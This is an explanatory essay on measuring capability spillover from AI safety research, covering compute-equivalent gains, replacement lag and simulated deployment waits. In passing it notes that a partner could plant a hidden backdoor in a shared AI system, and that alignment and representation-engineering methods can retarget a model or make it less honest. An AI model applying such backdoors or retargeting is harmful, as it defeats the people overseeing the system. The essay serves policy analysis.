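# Defining and measuring capability spillover from AI safety research

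## What capability spillover is and why it is measured

Capability spillover is an increase in general AI capability from research whose stated aim is safety. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers worked on it as a way to make AI systems do what people want, but it also made language models better products, since raters tend to prefer a smarter model's answers.

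Anyone who funds, conducts or shares safety research needs some estimate of its capability spillover. A foundation wants to know how much of its grant money speeds up AI in general. A laboratory has to decide which results to publish, and a government has to decide which research it can share with a rival state. Researchers have proposed several ways to estimate spillover, but these methods do not measure the same thing.

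### Terms

Safety research here means technical work on AI systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes it as work that makes AI more trustworthy and not merely more powerful. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) divides it into four areas. Robustness research helps a system withstand attacks and unusual situations. Monitoring research helps people spot hazards such as malicious use or hidden functions in a model. Alignment research tries to make the model itself less hazardous, for instance by making it less dishonest. Systemic safety research covers risks in the wider setting, such as malicious applications of AI. These descriptions classify research by its purpose, which does not determine what effects it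 will have.

General capability is what a model can do across many kinds of task. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe it as accuracy on typical tasks, multi-step decision-making in typical environments, and reasoning on typical problems. The word "typical" is needed because the no free lunch theorem implies that no learning method beats the others when performance is averaged over every task that can be defined mathematically, so "general" has to mean general across the tasks that people care about.

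Researchers usually estimate general capability from benchmarks, which are standardised tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Casper and colleagues give the example of a test of how reliably a model completes software tasks that take human professionals seconds, minutes or hours. They also warn of consistent gaps between AI agents' benchmark performance and what they do reliably in real work. Any measure of spillover that relies on benchmarks has the same limitation.

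The counterfactual for a piece of safety research is how AI would have developed if the research had never been done. If another team would have found the same method a few months later, the research brought the method forward by only those months, so its spillover is much smaller than the method's whole effect on capability.

Hendrycks and Mazeika introduced the term "capabilities externalities" with a thought experiment. In economics, an externality is an effect of someone's activity that falls on other people and is left out of that person's own accounts. Suppose a researcher has model A and tries to raise its score on a safety metric. The result might be model B, which scores higher on safety but is otherwise no more capable than A, or model C, which scores higher on safety and is also more capable in general. Both succeed on the metric, but model C's extra capability is an externality.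 Its net effect on safety is unclear, because a more intelligent model can avoid some failures and cause others. Their definition covers effects on the model the researcher is working on. Capability spillover also includes effects that appear later and in other people's models.

The thought experiment leads to the standard that safety research should improve safety by more than would have happened by default. Some improvement does happen by default, because pretraining (the first, broad phase of training on large amounts of data) improves several measures of robustness and monitoring as well as accuracy. Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate this with anomaly detection, the task of noticing that an input is unlike anything in the training data. Among ordinary image classifiers, the more accurate ones also detect anomalies better, so a researcher could report progress on anomaly detection just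 by building a more accurate classifier. Other methods improve detection without changing accuracy much. Such gains are differential progress, meaning progress beyond what the growth in capability over the same period would have brought anyway.

None of this makes capability bad in itself, as Hendrycks and Mazeika say. They also consider the objection that researchers need more capable models to study some long-term safety problems. They answer that many neglected safety problems do not require more capable models, and that the rest of the field is advancing capability anyway. The second point is a reason for safety researchers to leave capability work to others, but it also makes it more likely that someone else would soon have made any advance a safety team contributed by accident. Which consideration weighs more depends on the size of the spillover and on how soon others would have made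 the same advance, and neither is obvious without empirical study.

A commenter on the forum post *a note about differential technological development* made the related complaint that most of the ways a piece of work might advance alignment have not happened yet, so a person can argue that it does more good than harm or the reverse, and researchers have a motive to reach the favorable conclusion about their own work. This is probably the best short case for measuring spillover. The question has also become more pressing as AI systems take over parts of AI research. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), automation could speed up capability research and safety research by different amounts, and safety may be harder to speed up because it is harder to measure.

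### How spillover happens

Spillover is most direct when developers apply a safety technique and the model gets better at ordinary tasks. For example, Hendrycks and Mazeika divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration (whether the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right) and honesty (whether it reports what it internally represents as true). Training for accuracy plainly raises general capability, but work on calibration or honesty does not necessarily do so. Two projects labeled "truthfulness" could therefore differ greatly in spillover.

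Learning from human preferences has the same ambiguity. When people rate summaries, answers and code, they favor competence as well as good conduct, and a model trained on their ratings learns both. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that researchers who want less spillover could model more lasting human values, such as friendship or knowledge, instead of preferences about how well a task is done.

Spillover can also happen when other people reuse the ideas or tools of safety research. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives several examples. A software package that makes safety experiments easier to run may make capability experiments easier too. A demanding test of a dangerous ability gives anyone who wants to build that ability a score to aim at. Evaluators who want to know the most a model can do have to develop methods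 for drawing out its best performance, and developers can then use those methods in products. The paper's example of such a method is the instruction to "think step by step", which markedly improved language models' results on many tasks and which some developers later wrote into the standing instructions of their reasoning models. Because that instruction did not originate in safety research, it illustrates how this kind of spillover could happen but is not a recorded case of it.

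Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, can also produce capability spillover. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues note in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that a better understanding of a model's inner workings could help its overseers but also help people build more sophisticated and riskier applications. They call the general difficulty the "safety-capability paradox".

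The remaining route is commercial. Safety work can make a product easier to sell without making the underlying model more capable. Customers who held back because a system was erratic or insecure start to buy it, revenue rises, and some of the money pays for a more capable model. Casper and colleagues describe worries about reliability and security as leading bottlenecks to the adoption of AI agents, and they present progress on them as a help to innovation as much as a safeguard. They mean this as an argument for funding the research, but someone worried about the speed of AI development would see the same effect as a drawback. Casper and colleagues put the growth in revenue from frontier models at over 400 per cent in a year. Measuring this route would require knowing what share of that growth came from safety work, which the figure does not show.

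Each route produces different evidence. Testing a model with and without a technique will show whether the technique improves it directly. Reuse appears in other teams' work, often without acknowledgement and perhaps years later. The commercial effect appears in sales and investment, which are also affected by many other factors. A measure that suits one route can miss the others completely.

### Misuse and leaks

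People sometimes mistake two other side effects of safety research for spillover. The first is that better control of a model can make it easier to misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse by humans. Someone can use an AI system to carry out a harmful plan with many steps only if the system reliably follows instructions. The techniques are also general-purpose, so a person with enough access to a model can retrain it towards some other goal with the same method that made it harmless.

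In representation engineering, researchers identify the internal activity that goes with a trait such as honesty and then alter that activity to strengthen or weaken the trait. The same tool can make a model more honest or less honest, but it need not make the model better at chemistry or programming. The technique changes how existing ability is directed, whereas spillover changes how much ability there is. Misuse and spillover therefore call for different remedies. Restricting who can retrain a model may reduce misuse, but it does nothing about a method that has already made models everywhere more capable.

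The line between capability gains and other improvements is not perfectly sharp. A model that follows instructions more closely will often score higher on benchmarks even if it has learned nothing new, because part of any test is understanding what the question asks for. Benchmark-based measures will count that improvement as a capability gain. Whether they should depends partly on what the measure is for.

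The other side effect is the leak of sensitive information. Bucknall and colleagues describe a joint project to estimate the threat that AI-assisted cyberattacks pose to a country's digital infrastructure. The researchers might need detailed knowledge of that infrastructure, which the country would not want a rival to have. Leaking this knowledge would not make any AI system more capable. A leak can also concern AI itself, as when a visiting researcher learns how a laboratory trains its models. The visitor's country may then catch up, but the world's best models do not improve. Measuring only the worldwide frontier will not detect this transfer of existing capability.

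### Why states care

Rival states have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. As Bucknall and colleagues explain, both sides gained from preventing accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons. For AI, the question is how much safety research can be shared without also advancing capabilities.

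Existing rules give little help with it. American and Chinese researchers collaborate on AI more than researchers from any other pair of countries, including on safety. Academics who work with partners in a rival state typically have to consider the subject's potential for misuse, check the partner's institution against sanctions lists and consult export controls. Bucknall and colleagues point out that few of these tools deal with the particular features of a technology. For AI safety research they add four risks:

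- The research could advance the worldwide frontier of AI capability, including harmful capability.
- It could improve a rival's capability relative to one's own.
- It could expose sensitive information about other strategic technology.
- It could give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by planting a hidden backdoor in a shared system.

The first two risks both involve capability gains, but one can occur without the other. If every laboratory in the world adopts a method at once, the frontier advances, but the balance between two states may stay the same. The balance can also change without any advance in the frontier, when the weaker side gains a method that only it lacked. A leading state will worry most about a change in the balance, while anyone who fears powerful AI as such, including a state, will worry about the frontier. Bucknall and colleagues note that the risk of advancing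 the frontier could be a reason not to do some research at all, even without a partner.

They then grade four areas of research against the four risks.

| Area | Advances the worldwide frontier | Favours a rival | Exposes other sensitive information | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
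| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification mechanisms are technical procedures for confirming a claim about an AI system or its resources, such as how much computing power went into a training run. They tend to cause little capability spillover because confirming a claim about a system does not usually improve it. However, some formal methods could reveal properties of a model that its developers did not know about. States can limit this by agreeing in advance on what to verify. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allow observation flights over their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

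Protocols are written procedures and best practices, such as a common standard for reporting AI incidents. They are even better suited to cooperation, because writing down what all parties already know does not advance the frontier. Bucknall and colleagues consider infrastructure and evaluations more difficult, because shared computers and software serve many purposes and evaluators may have to share methods for eliciting a model's best performance. They do not conclude that states should avoid cooperating on either.

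The reasoning is sensible as far as it goes, but the grades have no unit. The scheme doesn't specify how many months of progress, or how many points on a benchmark, separate "minimal" from "moderate", so two governments that disagreed about a grade would have no way to settle it. The four areas also leave out most of the research that people worry about when they discuss spillover. The paper gives reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example of the problem but doesn't include alignment training among the areas it grades.

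Sorting by area has a further weakness, because work within one area can differ in how closely it is tied to capability. Blomquist and colleagues list evaluation frameworks for safety properties as clearly separable from capability, and evaluation frameworks that need sophisticated AI reasoning as tightly coupled to it. Both classifications are reasonable, so "evaluations" is too coarse a category for the decision a government has to make. Blomquist and colleagues call for reliable metrics to distinguish real safety improvements from capability-oriented work.

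The idea of low-risk areas has spread further than the evidence supports. Citing the analysis by Bucknall and colleagues, Casper and colleagues list certain verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations as areas of mutual interest. They write that sharing much of what researchers learn often benefits every party with little or no competitive disadvantage, and compare this to Boeing and Airbus cooperating on aviation safety. This may well be true of many projects, but evaluations were one of the two areas that Bucknall and colleagues found harder, and no one has yet measured the competitive disadvantage of sharing.

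### What a measure has to specify

A figure for spillover means little without a defined unit, baseline and time horizon. The unit might be months, benchmark points or dollars of investment. The baseline might be the same model without one technique, or a world in which nobody did the research. Estimates that use the second baseline have to allow for other people making the same discovery. The time horizon matters because some effects appear sooner than others. A test in the week of publication can catch a direct improvement to a model, but the investment that follows from a more saleable product may take years to arrive.

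The author also has to say who gains, whether that is the whole field, one company or one state. A result that reassures a funder worried about the worldwide frontier may not reassure a government worried about a particular rival. Finally, the author has to say whether the estimate covers a single finding, a method that rests on many findings, or a whole field such as interpretability. An average over a field can hide wide variation within it, as the example of truthfulness showed, and a harmless first paper can lead to a method with large effects.

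Three measures of capability spillover dominate the discussion. Counterfactual acceleration is the number of months earlier that a given level of capability arrives than it would have without the research. The capabilities correlation measures how closely many models' ranking on a safety benchmark follows their ranking on general capability. Gains in commercial deployability measure how much safety work widens the range of uses in which a company can deploy a model profitably and at acceptable risk.

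## Converting a technical gain into months of acceleration

Counterfactual acceleration is how much earlier a specified level of capability arrives with a piece of research than it would have without it. If a model that can do a certain job appears in January but would have appeared in March without the research, the research accelerated that level by two months. Only one of the two dates happens, so someone has to estimate the other. The level must be specified because the same research can bring one level forward by months and another not at all.

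Engineers see a technical gain as a higher benchmark score or a lower error rate. The usual way to convert that gain into months starts with estimating how much extra compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, would have produced the same improvement. The next step is to estimate how long the field takes to add that much compute.

### Measuring the gain

The most direct way to measure what a technique contributes is to remove it. In a removal experiment, or ablation, researchers train one model with the technique and one without it, keep everything else the same, and compare the results. Suppose the model with the technique solves 62 per cent of a set of tasks and the model without it solves 58 per cent. The researchers then train more models without the technique, on larger and larger compute budgets, until one also reaches 62 per cent. If that takes one and a half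 times the original budget, the technique has a compute-equivalent gain, g, of 1.5.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) uses this unit to compare techniques that developers apply after a model's main training, such as teaching it to use tools. Most of the techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute on the relevant benchmark, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. These gains on single benchmarks don't measure gains in general capability. A model that learns to use a web browser will do far better on questions that need a web search but hardly better on anything else. Measuring capability spillover therefore requires estimating g from a broad set of tests.

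The size of the gain also depends on the comparison, and the realistic comparison is with the next best alternative. A developer who had never heard of reinforcement learning from human feedback would have trained their chat model on example conversations or used another method that was already available. The gain over that model is smaller than the gain over the same model with no substitute for the method, which may be nearly useless as an assistant.

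Techniques also interact. If two of them fix the same weakness, removing either one alone reduces performance only a little, while removing both reduces it a lot, so multiplying their separate gains understates the joint gain. Removing a technique can also overstate its gain. Engineers tune the rest of a system around the techniques in it, so the system may do badly without one only because nobody has retuned what is left.

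Measuring the gain is also expensive, because every point on the comparison curve requires another training run. Few developers will repeat a frontier run to find out how much worse the model would be without the technique. Researchers therefore run most removal experiments on small models and assume that the gain carries over to large ones.

That assumption is doubtful for at least some techniques. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of five to fourteen months. Over the whole period, this comes to an efficiency gain of tens of thousands of times. Gundlach, Fogelson, Lynch and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of this gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed the period's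 main innovations from small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations, whose effects they took from the literature instead of testing, added less than another factor of ten.

Much of the rest came from replacing the LSTM, an older kind of network, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with compute, so it barely shows up in experiments on small models. For many of the other innovations Gundlach and colleagues tested, the gain varied little with scale.

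A safety technique could fall into either group, and an experiment at one size will not show which. Suppose g is 1.5 in a small test and doubles with every thousandfold increase in compute. A frontier model trained on a thousand times the test's compute would then have a gain of 3. The small test would understate the compute gain by a factor of two and, as the next step shows, the months of acceleration by an even larger factor. Repeating the experiment at two or three sizes would at least show whether g rises, falls or stays flat as compute increases.

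### Dividing by the trend

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Suppose that it grows by a factor r every year across the field, and that a given level of capability arrives when effective compute passes some threshold. A technique with gain g multiplies effective compute by g at once. Without the technique, the field has to wait until ordinary growth supplies the same factor. After m months, ordinary growth has multiplied effective compute by r^(m/12). Setting that equal to g and solving for m gives

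gain in months = 12 · ln(g) / ln(r)

With g = 1.5 and r = 4, the gain is 3.5 months. Both inputs are illustrative, and the result is sensitive to each. If effective compute grows only 2.5-fold a year, the same technique gains 5.3 months, and if it grows tenfold, 2.1 months. A technique gains less time in a fast-moving field because the field would have made the same progress sooner without it.

Published figures support a wide range of values for r. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates in its *Data Insights* series that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Compute spending at one developer, Anthropic, grew faster, quadrupling from $1.39 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, treats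 this rate as a fast case.

Neither figure is a growth rate for effective compute. Many of the chips run models for customers instead of training them, a dollar amount doesn't measure computation, and both figures leave out improvements in algorithms. If training compute grew as fast as chip sales and algorithms improved at the rate Ho and colleagues found, r would be about 7 and the example technique would be worth 2.5 months.

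Dividing by the observed trend is also mildly circular. If safety researchers have regularly contributed to algorithmic progress, the trend already includes their contributions and would be slower without them. This hardly matters for a single technique, but it could make the formula understate the acceleration from a whole field such as alignment research.

### Allowing for replacement

The 3.5 months assume that nobody else would ever have found the technique. Usually somebody would. Let D be the time of the discovery, L the replacement lag (how long it would have taken others to find the same thing or something equally good), and T the time at which the level of capability is reached with the technique in use. Without the original research, the technique would have become available at D + L. The direct acceleration is then

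min( gain in months, max( 0, D + L − T ) )

The formula covers three cases. If others would have found the technique before T, they would have reached the level on the same date, so the acceleration is zero. If they would have found it shortly after T, they would have reached the level as soon as they found it, so the acceleration is the time between T and their discovery. If they would have taken much longer, they would have reached the level through ordinary growth in compute before finding the technique, so the acceleration is the full gain in months.

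Take D = 0, a lag of 8 months and the gain of 3.5 months from before. All the inputs are still illustrative.

| Level reached, with the technique, at month | Time from then until others have the technique | Direct acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 months | 3.5 months |
| 6 | 2 months | 2 months |
| 24 | None: they have had it for 16 months | None |

If the formula is right, the same discovery would make a model that is six months away arrive two months sooner, but would not change when a model that is two years away arrives. This could reassure people who worry mainly about a distant and dangerous level of capability.

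It also limits how precisely L must be known. For the level reached at month 6, any lag longer than 9.5 months gives the maximum acceleration of 3.5 months, and any lag shorter than 6 months gives zero. L therefore needs a more precise estimate only if it might lie between 6 and 9.5 months.

The formula assumes that every developer uses a technique on the day it appears. But developers train large models in separate runs, and one who has just started a run may not be able to apply a new method until the next. A slight delay in discovery could therefore make a developer miss a whole run, while a long delay could have no effect if no run was due. These effects may roughly average out over many techniques, but for a single technique they can be larger than the acceleration the formula is meant to estimate.

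Two omissions are more serious because they could make a head start last. The first is reinvestment. A developer that buys chips with the proceeds of an early model still has them when competitors discover the technique themselves. The second is faster research. Developers use their best models to help build the next ones, so an earlier model may lead to an earlier successor. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* describes this loop, in which AI systems produce software improvements that lead to more capable systems, and so to further improvements. Shortages of compute and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work could weaken the loop.

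Nobody has good data on how strong the loop is. The same paper proposes that companies start collecting some by testing how well AI performs research tasks, surveying staff for estimates of how much faster they work, and running randomised trials that compare humans with AI. The surveys would be the easiest to adapt to the problem here, since a company could ask its safety staff and its capability staff the same questions.

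### Using a capability index as the clock

A technical gain can also be converted into time using a capability score, without estimating compute. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score for each model. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. At that rate, one point takes about 26 days, so a technique that raises a frontier model's score by two points is worth about 52 days, before allowing for replacement.

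This method is simpler than the route through compute because it needs no series of larger training runs and no estimate of r. It also uses a broad measure of capability from the start. But its precision is limited by the index's resolution. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model released in June 2026, a score of 162.5 with a 90 per cent interval from 159.3 to 165.8, which is about three points, or some 80 days, either way. A safety technique with a real effect of one point would fall within that uncertainty. Comparing the same base model with and without the technique can be more precise, since errors that affect both versions alike cancel out.

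The frontier does not advance evenly either. The top score rose by 0.3 points in the two months between GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro in 2025, then by 2.8 points in the six weeks before Gemini 3 Pro came out. The 26-day figure is an average over many such steps.

Two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek illustrate the conversion, although the technique that separates them came from capability research. DeepSeek built V3, released in December 2024, and R1, released the following month, on the same base model. The main difference was that R1 had extensive reinforcement learning to make it reason. V3 scores 133.1 on the index and R1 scores 139.7. At 14 points a year, the 6.6-point gap is worth between five and six months. Judging by the ends of the two models' intervals, the gap could be as small as 1.7 points or as large as 12.2, though this crude comparison ignores any errors the models share.

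The answer also changes with the choice of trend. Models without reasoning training improved by only 6 points a year, and on that trend the same gap is worth 13 months. Either choice is defensible, because the faster trend describes the field when R1 appeared, while the slower one is closer to a world in which nobody had found the technique. On either trend, R1 was a large gain for its developer but did not advance the worldwide frontier, because OpenAI's o1 had scored 142.7 a month earlier.

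The analyst's choice of where to place a break in the trend has a similar effect. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI put the break at April 2024 and found that the index rose about 8 points a year before it and 15 after it, so one point equalled 46 days of progress before the break and 24 after. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete. By that measure, progress sped up by 40 per cent in October 2024, whereas the index's rate of increase had nearly doubled.

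A capability index can be used to convert gains into months only if progress on it is roughly linear over time. Epoch AI therefore uses the logarithm of METR's task lengths, which turns steady doubling into a straight line. This suggests reporting a gain first in index points and then in months, and stating the trend used, so that readers who prefer a different trend can redo the conversion.

### Simulating the whole process

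Both clocks hold everything fixed except the technique, but a simulation can let the rest of the world respond. The modeller writes down how compute, research effort and the abilities of current models combine to produce the next models, then runs the simulation once with a change and once without it. The difference between the dates at which the two runs reach a milestone is the acceleration or delay. Since most of the inputs are uncertain, the modeller repeats this with many values and reports the median.

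The most detailed recent results concern deliberate delays, which are relevant to spillover because a delay is negative acceleration. In late November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by six weeks. He also proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve its successors, and committed Anthropic to a 14-day wait as an experiment.

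The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put these measures into its model of AI progress, and Lifland reported the results in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). A day later, Gould and Bostock used the group's latest model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), with superintelligence as the endpoint.

| Measure | Milestone | Median or central delay | Source |
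|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
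| 60- to 90-day wait | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The two sets of results come from the same family of models, so their close agreement is expected and is a check on the arithmetic more than on the assumptions. Lifland says the figures for the longer wait are medians of wide distributions and rest on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. The AI Futures Project also thinks its figure of 2 to 3 days for the pretraining delay is slightly too low.

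Even so, the gap between six weeks and three days is large, because research continues in that scenario while pretraining is stopped. Staff keep finding better methods, and the delayed run benefits from all of them when it starts. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) calls this build-up an "algorithmic overhang" and gives it as a reason to delay the internal use of new models instead of their training.

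A wait before internal use slows the research itself, because researchers cannot use the newest model. The effect is limited because, as Gould and Bostock explain, they carry on with the best model that has completed its wait, which is only slightly behind. The contrast also arises partly because the wait applies to each successive model, while Anthropic postponed a single run.

The effect of a change therefore depends on which bottleneck it affects. It seems reasonable to expect the same of spillover, although neither simulation tested it. A safety technique that saved six weeks of pretraining might bring dangerous capabilities forward by only a few days. A faster safety-testing method that let staff start using each new model two weeks sooner might bring later milestones forward by weeks, even though it would not raise any model's benchmark scores. A removal experiment would measure the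 testing method's gain as exactly 1, which converts to zero months.

In the replacement formula, acceleration shrinks to nothing as others catch up, whereas in the simulations the delay from a 14-day wait grows from two weeks at one milestone to four at a later one. The comparison is imperfect, because a wait that applies to every model keeps adding to the delay, while a discovery happens once. But it does show that small changes in pace can still affect the distant future once models help to build their successors. Whether a single early discovery would fade or compound remains open. A simulation could answer that, within its own assumptions, by giving one developer a technique at month 0 and the others the same technique at month 8.

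### A model with spillover in it

A paper by Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, is unusual in giving capability spillover its own term. Its model follows one laboratory that divides its compute between capability research (50 per cent), safety research (5 per cent) and customers (45 per cent). At full speed, the laboratory takes 18 months to get from an AI that automates coding to one that outperforms top experts. Gan assumes the compute shares and takes the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project.

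In the model, the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of the compute used for capability research, so halving that compute cuts the pace to about 71 per cent of its original level. This alone would delay the endpoint by 7.5 months. The delay is only 4.1 months because the laboratory's total compute doubles every six months, so a slowed laboratory has more compute by the time it does its later work.

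Spillover enters through a coefficient of 0.2. Each unit of safety compute counts as a fifth of a unit of capability research, so that the pace, relative to full speed, is

√( (x + 0.2·s) / (0.50 + 0.2·0.05) )

where x is the share of compute in capability research and s is the share in safety research. Suppose the laboratory raises its safety share from 5 to 14.5 per cent and takes the difference from customers, leaving capability research at 50 per cent. The formula then gives a pace about 1.8 per cent faster, and the laboratory reaches the endpoint roughly six days early. If safety compute were every bit as useful for capability as capability research, with a coefficient of 1, the endpoint would arrive just under four weeks early.

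These six days follow from a spillover coefficient of 0.2, which Gan assumes rather than estimates from experiments or laboratory records. That value appears in 3 of the 13 versions of the technology that the paper considers, and the main version has no spillover. Gan uses these versions to find out how much it would matter to a regulator not to know which one is true. Using a single coefficient also treats all safety work alike, so an hour of compute spent on human feedback speeds up capability as much as an hour spent looking for backdoors.

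The paper gives a reason to measure spillover. Gan imagines a regulator who must set the shares of compute in advance, within a limit on how much service customers lose. In the main comparison, the regulator's ignorance adds at most 5.9 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, compared with the best choice under full knowledge. Learning whether spillover exists would eliminate this added risk, while learning whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it.

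The explanation is that spillover brings better models to customers sooner, which leaves room within the limit for more safety research, and a regulator who doesn't know about the spillover fails to use that room. This result depends heavily on how the regulator's task is set up. A regulator whose only aim was to slow the frontier would see no benefit in better models arriving sooner. The added danger from spillover is too small to be the explanation. Under the same fixed shares, adding spillover to the main version raises the probability of catastrophe only from 58.1 to 58.7 per cent, in a scenario that starts from an assumed 75 per cent.

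To measure the coefficient, a laboratory would need to know how much capability progress its safety teams produced per unit of compute, and the same for its capability teams. Even the amount of compute used by safety teams is hard to establish at present. Anthropic's estimate that safety took about 6 per cent of its research compute, which Gan uses to support the assumed shares, is based on best-effort labels for a single week.

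## How soon others would have made the same discovery

The replacement lag often determines the estimate of acceleration. With the illustrative gain of 3.5 months from the previous section, a six-month lag means no acceleration for models more than six months away, while a two-year lag means the full 3.5 months for every model due in the next 20 months. An experiment can measure the gain, but nobody can observe the lag directly, because other people stop looking for a discovery once it is public.

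### The argument from replaceability

Many safety researchers assume that others would soon make the same discovery. The forum post *Project Proposal*, written during the debate over OpenAI's early language model GPT-2, describes a rough consensus that people in mainstream AI safety need not worry much about advancing capabilities. Its author thinks the best argument for this view is that someone else would probably do the same work, likely within six months. The author mostly agrees, having passed up several ambitious capability projects that other people did soon afterwards.

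Those projects could have made a researcher's career, so many people had a reason to try them. The experience is weaker evidence about safety work that unexpectedly affects capability. The author also suspects that motivated reasoning and groupthink support the consensus, and suggests that a few people spend up to two years examining it properly. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* goes further and asks for a higher standard of proof from anyone who claims that a piece of capability work will happen soon anyway, because such claims are easy to make and the few alignment researchers have little time to answer them. That is a reasonable rule for arguments, but it doesn't help estimate the lag.

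The replaceability argument holds only if enough other teams could make the discovery, they have a reason to look for it, and the idea is already in circulation.

The number of teams able to make a discovery depends on what it requires. Anyone with access to a model can find a better way of wording instructions, but only a handful of companies can find a training method that works only on very large models. Suppose each able team works independently and would make the discovery once in ten years on average. The expected wait is then one year with ten such teams and five years with two.

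In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1963) accepts that repeated discoveries look inevitable, but only under conditions that nobody has identified well. Historians count the scientists who solved a problem and usually don't know how many others worked on it and failed. He warns that funders who cut "wasteful duplication" by supporting only one or two teams could delay a discovery that had seemed certain.

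*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that frontier AI companies do too little safety research because they pay large costs upfront while much of the benefit goes to others. If so, fewer teams are looking for a safety technique than for an ordinary product improvement, and the lag before someone else finds it is longer. But every company has a reason to look for a technique that visibly improves products. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, for example, one participant expects that others would have built human feedback or something equally good. The lag should therefore be shortest when the commercial value is easy to foresee, and longest when safety researchers come across the technique while looking for something that no company wanted.

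Ideas can also circulate for a long time before anyone makes them work. A chain of thought is the step-by-step text that a reasoning model writes before its answer. According to the forum comment *Here's something that confuses me about o1/o3*, in 2022 and 2023 people often discussed using reinforcement learning to train models on such chains, but OpenAI did not release o1, its first reasoning model, until September 2024. The comment's author doesn't know why it took so long, and wonders whether the laboratories lacked money for the training or were too busy with other work. A team that had made the idea work in 2022 could have brought reasoning models forward by more than a year, even though the idea was already widely known.

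A further objection is that small accelerations add up when discoveries build on one another. If each of twelve successive steps takes a month less than it would have, and each has to wait for the one before, the last step arrives a year early. An earlier discovery frees the people who would have made it later to work on something else, which may also be capability research. The replacement lag depends, too, on whose absence one imagines. Suppose a foundation funds two teams that would find the same method a month apart, and nobody else would find it for two years. The faster team's lag is one month, and the slower team doesn't change the date of the discovery, but the foundation's lag is two years.

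"Within six months" is a guess, and using only its middle value gives the wrong answer. Suppose the median lag is six months and the chance of discovery stays constant over time. For a model due in six months, a lag of exactly six months gives zero acceleration, but averaging over all possible lags gives about 1.4 months, because there is a 50% chance that the lag is longer than six months.

### Simultaneous discoveries

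The oldest evidence about whether others would have made the same discovery comes from what Merton called multiples, discoveries that two or more people make independently, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes the hypothesis Merton later drew from such cases, that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", which would mean that discoveries made only once are the ones that need special explanation. Many of Henry Cavendish's results, for instance, stayed unknown after his death until other scientists found them again.

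Merton's hypothesis doesn't specify the length of the lag. Lists of famous cases can't either, since they show that independent discovery happens but not how often. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that tried to count it. In 1966 Hagstrom asked 1,947 academics about their current work, and 1.2 per cent said someone had already beaten them to it. If the academics were on average halfway through their projects, the risk of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5 per cent. Hill and Stein found a similar rate in structural biology, where more than one team independently worked out the structure of 2.9 per cent of proteins. Their data are unusually good because structural biologists normally deposit a finished model in a shared database before they publish, which leaves a record of the team that came second. Formal disputes over who invented something first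 affected only about 0.02 per cent of American patents.

Clancy then puts the chance that someone else publishes an idea at 2 to 3 per cent per year, assuming that a project takes a year and the chance stays constant. He also tries 10 per cent for an important idea. Under the same assumptions, each rate gives a median wait that can be compared with a lag of six months.

| Chance per year that someone else publishes the idea | Median wait | Chance that nobody does in 20 years |
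|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 34 years | 67 per cent |
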